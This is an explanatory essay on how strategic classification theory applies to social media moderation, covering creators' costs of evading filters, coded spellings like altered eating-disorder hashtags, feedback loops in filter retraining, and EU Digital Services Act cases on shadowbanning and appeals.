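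Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, introduced the standard model with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school. But if a school admitted children on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of books and never read them. In the model, an institution publishes its classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their features. They do so only if

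gain from passing > cost of the change

The institution wants to judge people by their original features, so it anticipates the changes and sets a stricter rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy if the costs of changing features are "separable". This roughly means that each version of a person's features can be assigned a number, and the cost of changing from one version to another is the difference between their numbers. For costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known fast method always works.

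*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises the separable-cost assumption as unrealistic because it implies that, for any two versions, changing one into the other takes no effort in at least one direction. But turning a spoken video into a silent one with captions takes work, and so does the reverse.

### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose a platform hides any post that scores above a threshold. Every user values reach at 3 units, and lowering a post's score by 0.1 takes 1 unit of effort or lost meaning. Harmless posts score 0.4 in group A and 0.7 in group B, perhaps because the people who labelled the training data didn't know B's dialect.

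| Threshold | Group | Cost of passing | What the user does | Reach minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A | 0 | Posts as written | 3 |
| 0.6 | B | 1 | Edits the post | 2 |
| 0.3 | A | 1 | Edits the post | 2 |
| 0.3 | B | 4 | Gives up | 0 |

The platform has a reason to lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3. At 0.6, disguising an abusive post that scores 0.8 costs the user 2 and still leaves them 1 ahead. At 0.3, disguising any post that originally scores 0.6 or more costs at least 3, so the user gains nothing. The lower threshold therefore blocks roughly the posts that a threshold of 0.6 would have blocked if nobody had edited anything, which is the institution's goal in Hardt and colleagues' model.

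But B's harmless posts start at 0.7, so a threshold of 0.6 would have wrongly blocked them if users hadn't edited them. B's users were doing extra work to correct the filter's mistake, and the lower threshold requires more work than is worthwhile for them.

After the change, only A's users still edit, because B's users have given up. Counting edits would therefore give the wrong impression that A's users are worse off.

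### The burden on people who deserved to pass

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, defined a measure that includes people who give up. They call it the social burden:

social burden = average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the lowest cost at which they could pass

The burden includes this cost whether or not anyone incurs it. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the burden from 0 to 1 for A and from 1 to 4 for B, so the gap between the groups grows from 1 to 3.

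Milli and colleagues proved that when an institution becomes more accurate by making its rule stricter than would be best if nobody adapted, it also increases the social burden. They also proved that a stricter rule widens the gap in burden between groups if deserving members of one group start with worse scores, as in the example. If the groups start with the same scores but one needs more effort for every change, the gap stays the same or widens. For instance, if B's changes take twice as much effort as A's, a rule that raises A's burden from 1 to 2 raises B's from 2 to 4, so the gap grows from 1 to 2.

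Milli and colleagues illustrated the result with 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so raising the score needed for a loan increased the burden on Black borrowers more. The difference in scores came from real data, but they had to assume how hard it is to raise a score by one point.

Their proofs also assume that the cost of a change depends only on how likely the old and new versions are to deserve approval. Replacing a coming-out video with a cake recipe would then have no cost if the two were equally likely to be harmless. The assumption may be tolerable for credit scores, but it fits speech poorly, because the creator loses the chance to say what they wanted.

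### When one group pays more for the same change

Unequal costs can cause unequal errors even if the classifier scores every original post correctly. Suppose reach is still worth 3, and a post from either group is harmless if its original score is 0.6 or below. Lowering a score by 0.1 now costs A's users 1 and B's users 2, so it is worthwhile for A's users to lower a score by up to 0.3, but for B's users by only up to 0.15.

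With a threshold of 0.3, the system classifies all of A's posts correctly but blocks B's harmless posts that start between 0.45 and 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.45 eliminates the errors for B, but A's users can then disguise violations that start between 0.6 and 0.75. Any threshold in between results in some of both errors.

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved a general version of this result. The only errors a sensibly chosen rule can make are wrongly admitting some members of the group with lower costs and wrongly excluding some members of the group with higher costs. Their main example is American college admissions, where richer applicants can pay for test preparation. They define cost broadly, to include time, information and how much a given expense matters to the person paying it.

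The model assumes that the institution must apply the same rule to everyone, which fits social media well because platforms often don't know which group a user belongs to. Other assumptions fit badly. The model also assumes that everyone knows the classifier and both groups' costs, and that people choose the best possible response. But platforms keep much of their systems secret, and nobody has published an estimate of what evasion costs each group.

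Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs hurts both groups. In one case, passing is worth 1, and the institution pays 44% of the costs of the disadvantaged group, B, but also raises the passing score from 0.398 to 0.546. For a member of B who starts at 0.35, the cost of passing rises from 0.47 to 0.99 despite the subsidy. For some qualified members of B, passing now costs more than it is worth. Members of the other group, A, who change their scores also face higher costs, and only the institution benefits.

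A platform could do something similar if it taught creators how to avoid its filter and then tightened the filter because avoiding it had become easier. An institution can prevent the harm in Hu and colleagues' example by leaving its rule unchanged, and they don't say that subsidies always backfire.

### A proof that leaves out the wrongly flagged user

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues applied this theory to moderation in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025). In their model, each user has something they want to say, but a harmful trend tempts them to exaggerate it to get attention. They define distortion as the squared distance between the post the user intended and the one they publish, and they prove that a filter never increases it.

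The reasoning is easiest to follow with posts on a single line, where a higher position means closer to the trend. A user who starts at x and publishes at z gets

z − c(z − x)²

if the filter accepts the post. The first term is the attention, and the second is the cost of departing from what they meant. Without a filter, the user moves to x + 1/(2c). If c is 5, that is a shift of 0.1 towards the trend.

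The table shows how adding a filter that blocks everything above 1 affects two users, one whose original post the filter would accept and one whose original post it would flag.

| | Original accepted | Original flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Published position without a filter | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Published position with the filter | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared change without a filter | 0.01 | 0.01 |
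| Squared change with the filter | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Distortion counted with the filter | 0.0025 | 0 |

The filter keeps the first user's post closer to what they meant, but it makes the second user change their post four times as much, by the squared measure, as they would without it. The proof still holds because Ahmadi and colleagues set distortion to zero whenever the filter would have flagged the original post. They call rewriting such a post a "beneficial manipulation".

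That is reasonable if the original post was election misinformation, the kind of trend they have in mind, but not if it was a harmless coming-out video that the filter misjudged. The model can't tell the two apart because its only record of whether a post is harmful is the filter's decision. It therefore leaves out the rewriting done by the users whom a biased filter hurts most.

Ahmadi and colleagues also protect free speech by limiting the share of users whose preferred posts the filter may block. But the limit applies to the population as a whole, so a 5% limit would let a filter block every post by a group that makes up 5% of users.

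The definition could instead count the change to every harmless post, however the filter classified the original. The table's second user would then be a counterexample to the claim that a filter never increases distortion. The platform would need people to judge which posts were harmless, and it is difficult to get labellers to agree. Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, so they can't show how often a real filter would make harmless users rewrite their posts.

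### What creators report paying

The models represent cost as a single number, but creators describe several kinds of cost. For *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight creators, several of them pole dancers. Seven of the eight also kept a diary for four weeks. All eight belonged to a racial, gender or sexual minority and believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year.

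Much of the work was mental and emotional. A pole dancer in Sydney planned camera angles and turned one trick around to make it less revealing. On TikTok she sometimes wore leggings instead of pole wear, which made it harder to move. A plus-size, non-binary creator in Toronto said that having to censor their images and words made them feel "unworthy of being seen and heard".

Kojah and colleagues use "misdirected labour" for work that serves the algorithm without advancing the creator's own goals. One artist posted a video the day before any image she especially wanted people to see, because she believed Instagram would then boost both. She also altered words such as "porn". She said she didn't know whether such tactics worked or were "just superstitious".

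Even people who know how a classifier works can try to improve the wrong features. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) ran user studies in which people were told how much each feature counted and then chose which to improve. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important, and did worse when there were more features.

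Ebrahimi and colleagues also worked out the theoretical effects of such mistakes. Some people change too little and fail, some change more than they need to, and others change when they would have passed anyway. Some give up because they wrongly think they can't pass. These studies didn't involve social media, but creators have less information than the participants did, so they have at least as much room for error.

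Creators also did what Kojah and colleagues call community labour. They shared tips and screenshots of platform notices, and some joined groups whose members like and repost one another's work. One participant had some success with these groups and another had little. A participant who sold adult content learned from other creators to link to it from a separate account, so that Instagram might delete that account instead of her main one.

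Some of the time it takes to learn these tactics doesn't depend on how many posts a person publishes, and the simple models leave this out. Ten hours of learning adds 6 minutes per post for someone who publishes 100 posts, but two hours per post for someone who publishes five. A creator with experienced friends may need much less time to learn. Including learning time, the same edit could therefore take one person longer than another even if their posts have the same score.

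Participants also linked low visibility to lost customers and earnings, although Kojah and colleagues give no amounts. One said that toning down posts naturally brought fewer likes. In the example with two groups, reach is worth 3 both before and after editing. If the edit makes the post less appealing and lowers that value to 2, B's user at the 0.6 threshold ends up with 1 instead of 2.

### Posts that never appear

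Some creators posted less. One man decided not to post photographs from a fetish shoot, which he thought were excellent, because he didn't know what Instagram counted as sexual activity. The creator in Toronto stopped posting for two to four days at a time when they suspected a shadowban. The artist almost entirely left TikTok, where she had more than 10,000 followers but was getting about 200 views per video.

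She had also refused to alter "lesbian", "autism" or "disability", and thought this was probably why her TikTok account would never recover. In the standard model's terms, no amount of reach was worth changing those words, and her refusal would count as a choice not to adapt. But she lost an audience because of it.

Self-silencing can make a filter look more accurate than it is. Suppose a group plans to publish 1,000 harmless posts and the filter would flag 100 of them, a false positive rate of 10%. If members learn which posts are risky and withhold 80 of those 100, the filter flags 20 of the remaining 920. The measured rate falls to 2.2%, although the filter hasn't changed. The platform records fewer removals and appeals but has no record of the 80 withheld posts.

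Kojah and colleagues' study gives evidence of the kinds of burden that a comparison between groups should measure, but it can't show that marginalised creators bear a heavier burden than others. All the participants were marginalised and already suspected shadowbanning, and nobody confirmed that a platform had restricted their posts. Some thought that men or thinner people could post similar images freely, but the researchers didn't study any such creators for comparison.

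### Which predictions have faced a test

Good evidence from platforms supports the basic premise that people change their posts to get past a filter. For example, Roblox users reworded messages after the filter blocked them. There is weaker evidence that people weigh the benefits of changing a post against the drawbacks. If they did, they should change more when they have more to lose, as in sponsored videos, but creators of Chinese film recaps didn't alter more words overall in those videos.

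Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It classified reviews more accurately than a standard method even when spammers gamed the system only a little. The reviews were real, but the researchers had to estimate how hard each change would be for a spammer. They also didn't compare groups of honest users.

The models assume that people know what the classifier decides, and a study of Facebook comments suggests that this knowledge affects whether they adapt. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared comments that Facebook removed, with a notice to the commenter, and comments that it hid. Removal made commenters less likely to post similar comments later, while hiding had no significant effect. People can hardly adapt to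 a decision they don't know about, although the creators in Kojah and colleagues' study adapted to decisions they only suspected.

Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the later trial, Nextdoor hid posts with a Perspective API toxicity score of 0.70 or more from half the users' feeds. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but the filter had no significant effect on how much they posted or how offensive their own posts were.

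Grüning and Katsaros randomly chose whose feeds to filter, not whose posts to hide, so authors in either half of the trial could have lost readers. The trial therefore can't test whether authors adapt when a platform hides their posts. It does show that a real platform has used Perspective scores to decide what people see. The filter may have hidden harmless posts in African American English, which Perspective has trouble scoring, but the researchers don't report results by dialect or race.

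None of these studies measured whether one group needs more effort than another to get a harmless post past the same filter, or whether a stricter threshold widens the gap. A platform could test this by applying a stricter threshold to the posts of randomly chosen authors and telling them when it limits a post. It could then compare how often authors writing in different dialects edit a harmless post, how long they spend on it and how often they abandon it. Researchers would also have to ask all these authors what they decided not to write, because the platform has no record of posts they never started.

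## How evasion changes later moderation

When many creators write "le$bean", a platform can look for that spelling too. After a platform penalises a term, users replace it, and reviewers or software detect the replacement. The platform then adds the replacement to a word list or trains its next filter on posts that contain it. Users who notice the new penalty switch again.

### Which steps outsiders can see

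When Meta's reviewers find a violation, they record which rule the post breaks, and Meta uses these labels to improve the software that searches for similar posts. Meta calls this a "human-technology feedback loop" in *How technology helps prioritize review*. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* quotes Facebook as saying that, with an earlier model, each human review of a violation improved its systems "globally instead of just in the reviewer's language". A reviewer's mistake could presumably affect moderation in other languages too.

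The role of word lists is less clear. YouTube told BBC News that it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok made similar denials. But Meta's *Training review teams* describes a tool that highlights slurs for reviewers according to region, which must depend on a list or something similar. Highlighting a word doesn't ban it but could affect the reviewer's decision, since labellers in Sap and colleagues' experiment gave different ratings when they saw an estimate of the author's dialect. The reviewer's decision then helps to train the software.

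Outsiders can see how users respond to moderation. In October 2021 an Instagram user wrote "vachscenes" for "vaccines" and said in the caption that this was to test whether Instagram would still attach its Covid-19 information label. PolitiFact reported that the post had no label eight days later. Most users get no such clear result. TikTok doesn't publish a list of banned words, according to PBS's *Is social media censorship unaliving language?*, so creators may start avoiding a word that it never penalised.

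The steps between users' evasion and a platform's later moderation are mostly hidden. The studies below measure what users did after a platform acted, but none tracks how a word moves from a company's review queue into its next filter.

### Instagram's ban on eating disorder tags

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, such as "#thinspo", and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (2016), by Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, is the founding study of how users responded. They collected public posts from January 2011 to November 2014 and identified 17 tags that Instagram had restricted. They then searched for altered versions of these tags and, after checking them by hand, kept 672, about 40 per original tag.

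Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) used the same data in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* to measure how far the tags had moved from their original spellings, by counting the letters or symbols a user would have to insert, delete or replace. "#Anarexia" is one change from "#anorexia", and "#anoreksya" is three. The table covers about 2.4 million posts that contained an original or altered tag. A post can count in more than one row.

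| Changes from the original | Different altered tags | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

Altered tags became more common after the ban, and the growth was strongest among tags with three or four changes. But some altered tags were ordinary words rather than disguises, such as "#bulimic" and "#eatingdisorders", which were among the most common tags with one change. The most common tags with three or four changes were versions of "#secretsociety123", so some of the apparent growth in complexity may reflect the popularity of one name.

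Twitter had not restricted these tags, so it serves as a comparison. On Instagram, 51.9% of posts with an original or altered tag had an altered one, compared with 15.0% of 4,043 tweets. The Instagram share was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban than before it, while the Twitter share did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the ban caused much of the shift. The difference between 51.9% and 15.0% is less reliable because the researchers searched Twitter for spellings they had found on Instagram, so they would have missed any that only Twitter users had invented. They also couldn't search Instagram directly for many banned tags, so they may have collected too few posts with the original spellings.

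Chancellor and colleagues reported that participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used altered tags. Posts with these tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). This evidence doesn't establish the headline's claim, because the most committed members may have been both the most willing to alter tags and the most active anyway. When Stewart and colleagues controlled for each member's usual popularity, an altered tag was not in itself associated with more likes or comments. Posts with more heavily altered tags got slightly more likes, but not more comments.

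They also found that newcomers drove the change. People were most likely to use altered tags in their first weeks of posting about eating disorders and then drifted back towards standard spellings, but each new wave of members altered the tags more than the last. New members may have been trying to prove that they belonged. Some may also have been people Instagram had banned who returned with new accounts. They would look like newcomers in the data and would have good reason to disguise their tags more heavily the second time.

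### Later evidence from other platforms

TikTok users have responded to moderation in similar ways. TikTok banned the term "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", which some misogynistic groups use for themselves. Creators from those groups switched to altered forms of "blackpill", another of their terms, according to GNET, a research network on extremism. At the time, most of the top results for "incels" were videos that explained the ideology and warned against it, so extending the ban to the plural would have mainly hidden videos critical of the ideology.

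Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found the same mixture in TikTok posts about eating disorders. They examined 612 hashtags that each appeared at least 30 times in a collection of 14,816 posts, and judged ten to be coded. All ten usually appeared alongside tags about recovery. Posts with the five most common coded tags often gave recovery advice, while many videos with another of the ten glorified eating disorders. TikTok had blocked searches for three of the coded tags and for the ordinary tag "#edrecovery", and directed people who searched for them to mental health resources. People offering recovery advice therefore had much the same reason to alter a tag as people promoting eating disorders.

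Bickham and colleagues didn't compare posts from before and after each block, so we can't tell from their collection whether the blocks caused the alterations. Some of the tags that look coded may not be. "#Edrecocery" could have begun as a typing error, since C is next to V on most keyboards, and "#anoreksja" is the Polish word for anorexia.

Users can also adopt a word that a platform can't easily block. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, give the examples "#edsheeran" and "#3D", which resemble the abbreviation "ED" but are mostly used by Ed Sheeran fans and people who make 3D models. They call evasion "self-compounding" because each ban leads users to new spellings, innocent words like these, or images and sounds that a text filter can't read. They base this claim on earlier research and examples,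 and propose a continually updated video dataset that would make the cycle easier to measure.

The cycle of evasion and moderation continues only if posts are penalized, and some harmful posts aren't. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked TikTok videos and accounts that used sounds popular with the far right. Very little of the hateful material disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the sound or text. TikTok's report that it makes 99.5% of removals before any user report doesn't contradict this, because the figure excludes videos that stay up.

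Moderation may also help, even though the Instagram study found that bans can make things worse. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. Twitter, which moderated the subject least, had the most toxic discussions, and people who promoted anorexia there formed close groups with few links to anyone else. Discussions on Reddit and TikTok were more about recovery.

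Other differences between the platforms could explain part of this. In 2018, before the study period, Reddit had also closed its forums that promoted eating disorders, and some of their members may have moved to Twitter. If so, Reddit looks better partly because those users moved. Still, a ban can lead determined users to invent new tags and also keep many other people from finding their posts, and the spelling counts measure only the first effect.

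### How the loop can deepen unequal treatment

Even if reviewers made no mistakes, their labels could skew the next filter, because reviewers don't see a random sample of posts. Meta says its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. It now ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Both methods are reasonable ways to use reviewers' time, but they fill the training data with posts that users reported or the existing software ranked highly.

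Suppose a code word appears in 800 harmless posts and 200 abusive ones. People report the abusive posts more readily, so moderators end up reviewing 100 of each. When these reviewed posts become training data, 50% of the examples containing the word are abusive, although the true share is 20%. A filter trained on this data will tend to score the word too harshly and wrongly flag more posts from the community that uses it harmlessly.

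The platform could correct the imbalance if it knew how likely each kind of post was to reach a reviewer. Here the chance was 12.5% for a harmless post and 50% for an abusive one, so each reviewed harmless post stands for eight posts and each abusive one for two:

(100 × 2) ÷ (100 × 8 + 100 × 2) = 20%

With user reports, the platform doesn't know these chances. It could instead label a random sample of posts that contain the word. Meta already samples views to estimate how common violations are.

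Wrong labels are a separate problem. If reviewers don't know the dialect and mistake 20 of the 100 harmless posts for abuse, 60% of the training examples containing the word will be labelled abusive. Even with the correct weights, the figure would be 36%, because each of the 20 mistakes now stands for eight posts. This repeats the original labelling bias, but with labels from the platform's own enforcement. Coordinated false reporting could lower the figure or raise it, because each extra review adds a harmless example if the reviewer correctly rejects the report, but is also another chance to make a mistake.

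Software can produce labels too. Huertas-García and colleagues note that posts flagged by automated systems can serve as further training data. If a platform used them without a human check, wrongly removed posts would train the system to remove similar ones. The risk would be greatest at a company like TikTok if it trains on unreviewed removals, because people review only about 6% of its removals in the EU.

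Filters can also learn to associate a community's words with abuse when abusers use the same words. ISD's *Hidden hate* (2025) describes TikTok users who put text in Amharic, a language spoken by millions of Ethiopians, beside hateful text in European languages to get past the filters. A filter trained on enough of these posts could learn to treat Amharic itself as a sign of hate and flag harmless posts by Amharic speakers. If the platform also lowered its threshold for flagging posts to catch more abusers, most of the additional mistakes would affect people whose harmless posts already scored high.

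No source here shows that TikTok's filter has learned this about Amharic. Meta's descriptions establish that reviewed posts are not a random sample and that reviewers' decisions train its software. The inference that this makes the software less fair to particular groups is plausible, but outsiders would need error rates for each group before and after retraining to check it.

### When retraining settles and when it doesn't

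The example treats the 1,000 posts as fixed, but a penalty changes who keeps using the word. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models that change the data they are later trained on. It calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which people cause the change by altering their features.

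Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that appear once someone puts that model to use. Retraining means repeatedly choosing

θ_next = the model with the lowest average error on D(θ_current)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced returns the same model, because it is already the best one for that data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate model is judged on the data it would produce. The two can differ because retraining does not account for how the data would change under another model.

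To apply this to the code word, assume that reviewers now see a random sample and make no mistakes. The filter gives the word a score equal to the share of its uses that were abusive in the latest data. With no penalty, that share is 20%. As the score rises, harmless users give up the word while the abusers stay, so that

abusive share = 0.20 + 0.5 × current score

The first filter gives the word a score of 0.20. Under that filter, the abusive share of posts with the word rises to 0.30. It rises to 0.35 after retraining and 0.375 after a second retraining, and eventually settles at 0.40, because 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. The filter then looks perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the posts with the word are abusive. But if all 200 abusive posts are still there, only 300 of the 800 harmless ones remain.

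The reverse happens if the abusers leave faster. With a minus sign in the formula, the share falls to 0.10, rises to 0.15 and settles near 0.13. So whether the loop hurts the community that started with the word depends on who leaves first, and there is little evidence on that. On TikTok, the misogynistic creators seem to have moved away from "incel" while their critics went on using "incels".

Repeatedly retraining a filter doesn't always make it stable. Suppose a platform penalises any word that is abusive in more than 30% of its uses. Abusers account for 40% of one word's uses when there is no penalty, but they quickly stop using it once it is penalised, and their share drops to 5%. The retrained filter lifts the penalty, the abusers return to the word, and the next filter restores the penalty. The cycle occurs because a small change in the score, from just below the threshold to just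 above it, causes a very large change in the data.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data respond only modestly to changes in the model and the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves up from a single lowest point). Each retraining then shrinks the remaining distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion, such as the half in the first example. Under closely related conditions, the stable and optimal models are also near each other. If any of the conditions for settling fails, retraining may never settle. The large neural networks that platforms use generally don't have strongly convex error measures, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

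Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that when people react strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute. It also proves that learning methods reach a form of stability, however people respond, if they do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a similar result for generative models trained on their own output. Retraining stabilizes if a small enough share of the new training data comes from earlier models. A filter trained on its own removals is a different case, but the result gives some reason to limit how many removals go into its training data.

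These results come from mathematics and simulated responses, not from records of a moderation system. The theory also assumes that the data a given model produces doesn't change over time. On Instagram, users kept altering their tags more heavily for at least two years after the 2012 ban, so either their response kept changing or Instagram kept changing the rules. Fillies and colleagues describe evasion and detection as a "continuous spiral", but their experiment covers only one round because its seven models never retrained.

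Self-silencing can even count as success by the theory's standard, because if every harmless user stopped using the code word, a filter that removed every remaining use would make no errors.

### What can slow or reverse the loop

Correcting wrong labels can undo some of the damage. Facebook said in *Hard Questions* (2018) that it audited a sample of reviewers' decisions each week to find mistakes. Successful appeals can also help if the platform changes the label in its training data. In the code-word example, correcting 10 of the 20 wrong labels would lower the apparent abusive share from 60% to 55%. Correcting all 20 would lower it only to 50%, because the reviewed posts would still not be a random sample.

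A model that analyzes the whole post can rely less on single words as warning signs. In 2018 Facebook relied on human reviewers to tell whether a slur was hostile or reclaimed. Meta now tests each new AI model against its most experienced reviewers and monitors it for unexpected changes after release, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. These checks should catch a model that suddenly starts removing a harmless phrase, provided those reviewers know what the phrase means.

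Moderation systems can learn to catch some new spellings before anyone uses them. Huertas-García and colleagues wrote a program that disguises words by swapping letters for symbols, adding punctuation or reordering syllables, and used its output to train a model that finds disguised words in five languages. The model's F1 score was 0.88. This training helps moderation catch up faster with spellings like "le$bean", but doesn't help with code words like "accountant", which are spelled normally.

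A code word can become too common to ban. Dash has heard people say "he unalived himself" aloud, where there is no filter to avoid. In *Are we cooked?* (Zomorodi, Cloutier and Meshkinpour, 2026), the linguist Adam Aleksic argues that what people see on platforms is changing how they speak online and offline. Neither measures how widely people use such words in speech. But if the code word in the example spread to 79,800 harmless posts and still appeared in the same 200 abusive ones, a ban would remove 399 harmless posts for every abusive one.

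That protects people who use the word harmlessly, but it makes the subject harder to avoid for people who don't want to see it. Someone who has set an app to hide posts containing "suicide" will still see posts that say "unalive", and Dash points out that such filters stop working when everyone uses misspellings and euphemisms. A user can add "unalive" to the filter, but then has to add each new term that replaces it.

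Dash also worries that AI systems trained on this language will lack information about the subjects people can't name. That seems unlikely for a subject like genocide, which books and news reports discuss in plain words. The models are more likely to learn "unalive" as another word for dying, and a platform that uses them can then recognize the word without having to list it.

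## What notices, appeals and better filters can correct

Notices reveal hidden penalties, such as demotions, so that creators can appeal them. Appeals can reverse individual mistakes, but winning one doesn't stop the same filter from flagging the creator's next post. Recurring mistakes require a change to the filter or its threshold. The European Union has made notices and appeals a legal right, but platforms still mostly decide for themselves how good their filters need to be.

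### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to give a user a clear and specific explanation when it restricts a post that it considers illegal or against its terms. The requirement covers removing or demoting posts, suspending accounts and withholding payments. The explanation must state what the platform did, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which law or rule the post broke and how the user can challenge the decision.

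Article 17 doesn't cover a post that ranks low only because the recommendation system predicts few likes. It is less clear whether the article covers "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking a rule.

### Mekić v. X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD student who paid for X's Premium service, posted criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child abuse material. Other users told him they couldn't find him, according to Leiden University (2025). X had stopped suggesting his account when people typed his name. It had also removed his posts from search results and from the feeds of people who didn't follow him.

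When Mekić complained, X sent an automatic reply that pointed to its help centre. In January 2024, after he had sued, X's lawyers told him that his post had triggered a temporary restriction on his account and that X had since found the post broke no rule. X's automated systems for detecting child sexual exploitation had apparently misclassified his argument about the subject as exploitation material.

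Mekić represented himself in a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000 and asked for $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that he thought he had paid for nothing. In July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had broken both its contract with him and Article 17. X argued that it had restricted an account, not a specific post, but the court reasoned that hiding an account also hides its posts. X also relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time for any reason, which the court found unfair to consumers. When X said that explaining its restrictions would be disproportionate given how many posts it carries, the court answered that the DSA holds large platforms to a higher standard of transparency.

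Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, knew of no earlier ruling on shadowbanning under Article 17. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that Mekić's restriction was unusually easy to prove, because anyone could type his name and see that the account was missing. Someone whose posts rank lower in other people's feeds has no such test and might fail to convince a court. X also admitted its mistake, so the court didn't have to decide whether a user can claim damages for a hidden restriction that was otherwise justified.

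A Belgian court awarded the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 in symbolic damages because Meta had wrongly restricted him without disclosing it. The case relied on data protection law because the events predated the DSA.

### Enforcement beyond one user

In 2024, Leerssen thought large platforms were seriously failing to comply with Article 17. A lawsuit by one legally trained user does little to correct that unless regulators make platforms send the notices to everyone.

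The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain their case or supply evidence, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted commitments from Meta, made them legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

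The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files. Users will also be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The investigation into how visible Meta makes political content, which bears most directly on hidden demotion, was still open when the article was published.

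Meta avoided a possible fine by making these promises. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), objects that they don't solve problems such as unjustified account suspensions. Easier reporting could even make things slightly worse for people who are falsely reported, although it would also help those who report honestly.

Private groups can also enforce the DSA. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because users had trouble finding and permanently keeping a feed that isn't based on profiling. It won a court order in October 2025, and Meta changed its design for Dutch users in January 2026, according to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. A feed without profiling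 avoids wrong guesses about a user's tastes, but a platform could still demote posts within it.

### Who gets to appeal

When a platform removes or demotes a post, the DSA lets the author complain to the platform, go to an out-of-court dispute body or sue. But authors can't dispute a decision they don't know about. Suppose a platform wrongly demotes 1,000 posts, and 300 of the authors find out. If a third of those appeal and half of the appeals succeed, the platform restores 50 posts. If it notified all 1,000 authors and the same proportions appealed and won, it would restore about 167. The other 833 or so would stay demoted because their authors didn't appeal or lost.

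Published reversal figures, such as TikTok's 3.3%, therefore depend on who appeals as well as how many decisions were wrong. Help with an appeal may also matter. Meta reversed its decision in 26% of the cases 7amleh collected, where users had an organisation arguing for them. However, those cases were also more likely to be mistakes.

The text box on an appeal form should help most where the filter lacked context. A user can write that she is a lesbian describing her own life, or that a slur appears in a quotation, and a reviewer can take that into account. It helps less if the reviewer distrusts the explanation or the rule itself forbids the post, and an appeal can't help with posts that users decided not to publish.

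### Whether explanations help abusers

Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that Article 17 makes sites explain their moderation decisions to trolls. Article 17 may also outlaw shadowbanning in its original sense, which works only if the troll doesn't notice. Leerssen agrees that explanations can in theory help spammers and criminals evade filters. He notes that Article 17 has only limited exceptions, for misleading commercial content and law enforcement, but thinks the danger is remote while platforms explain so little.

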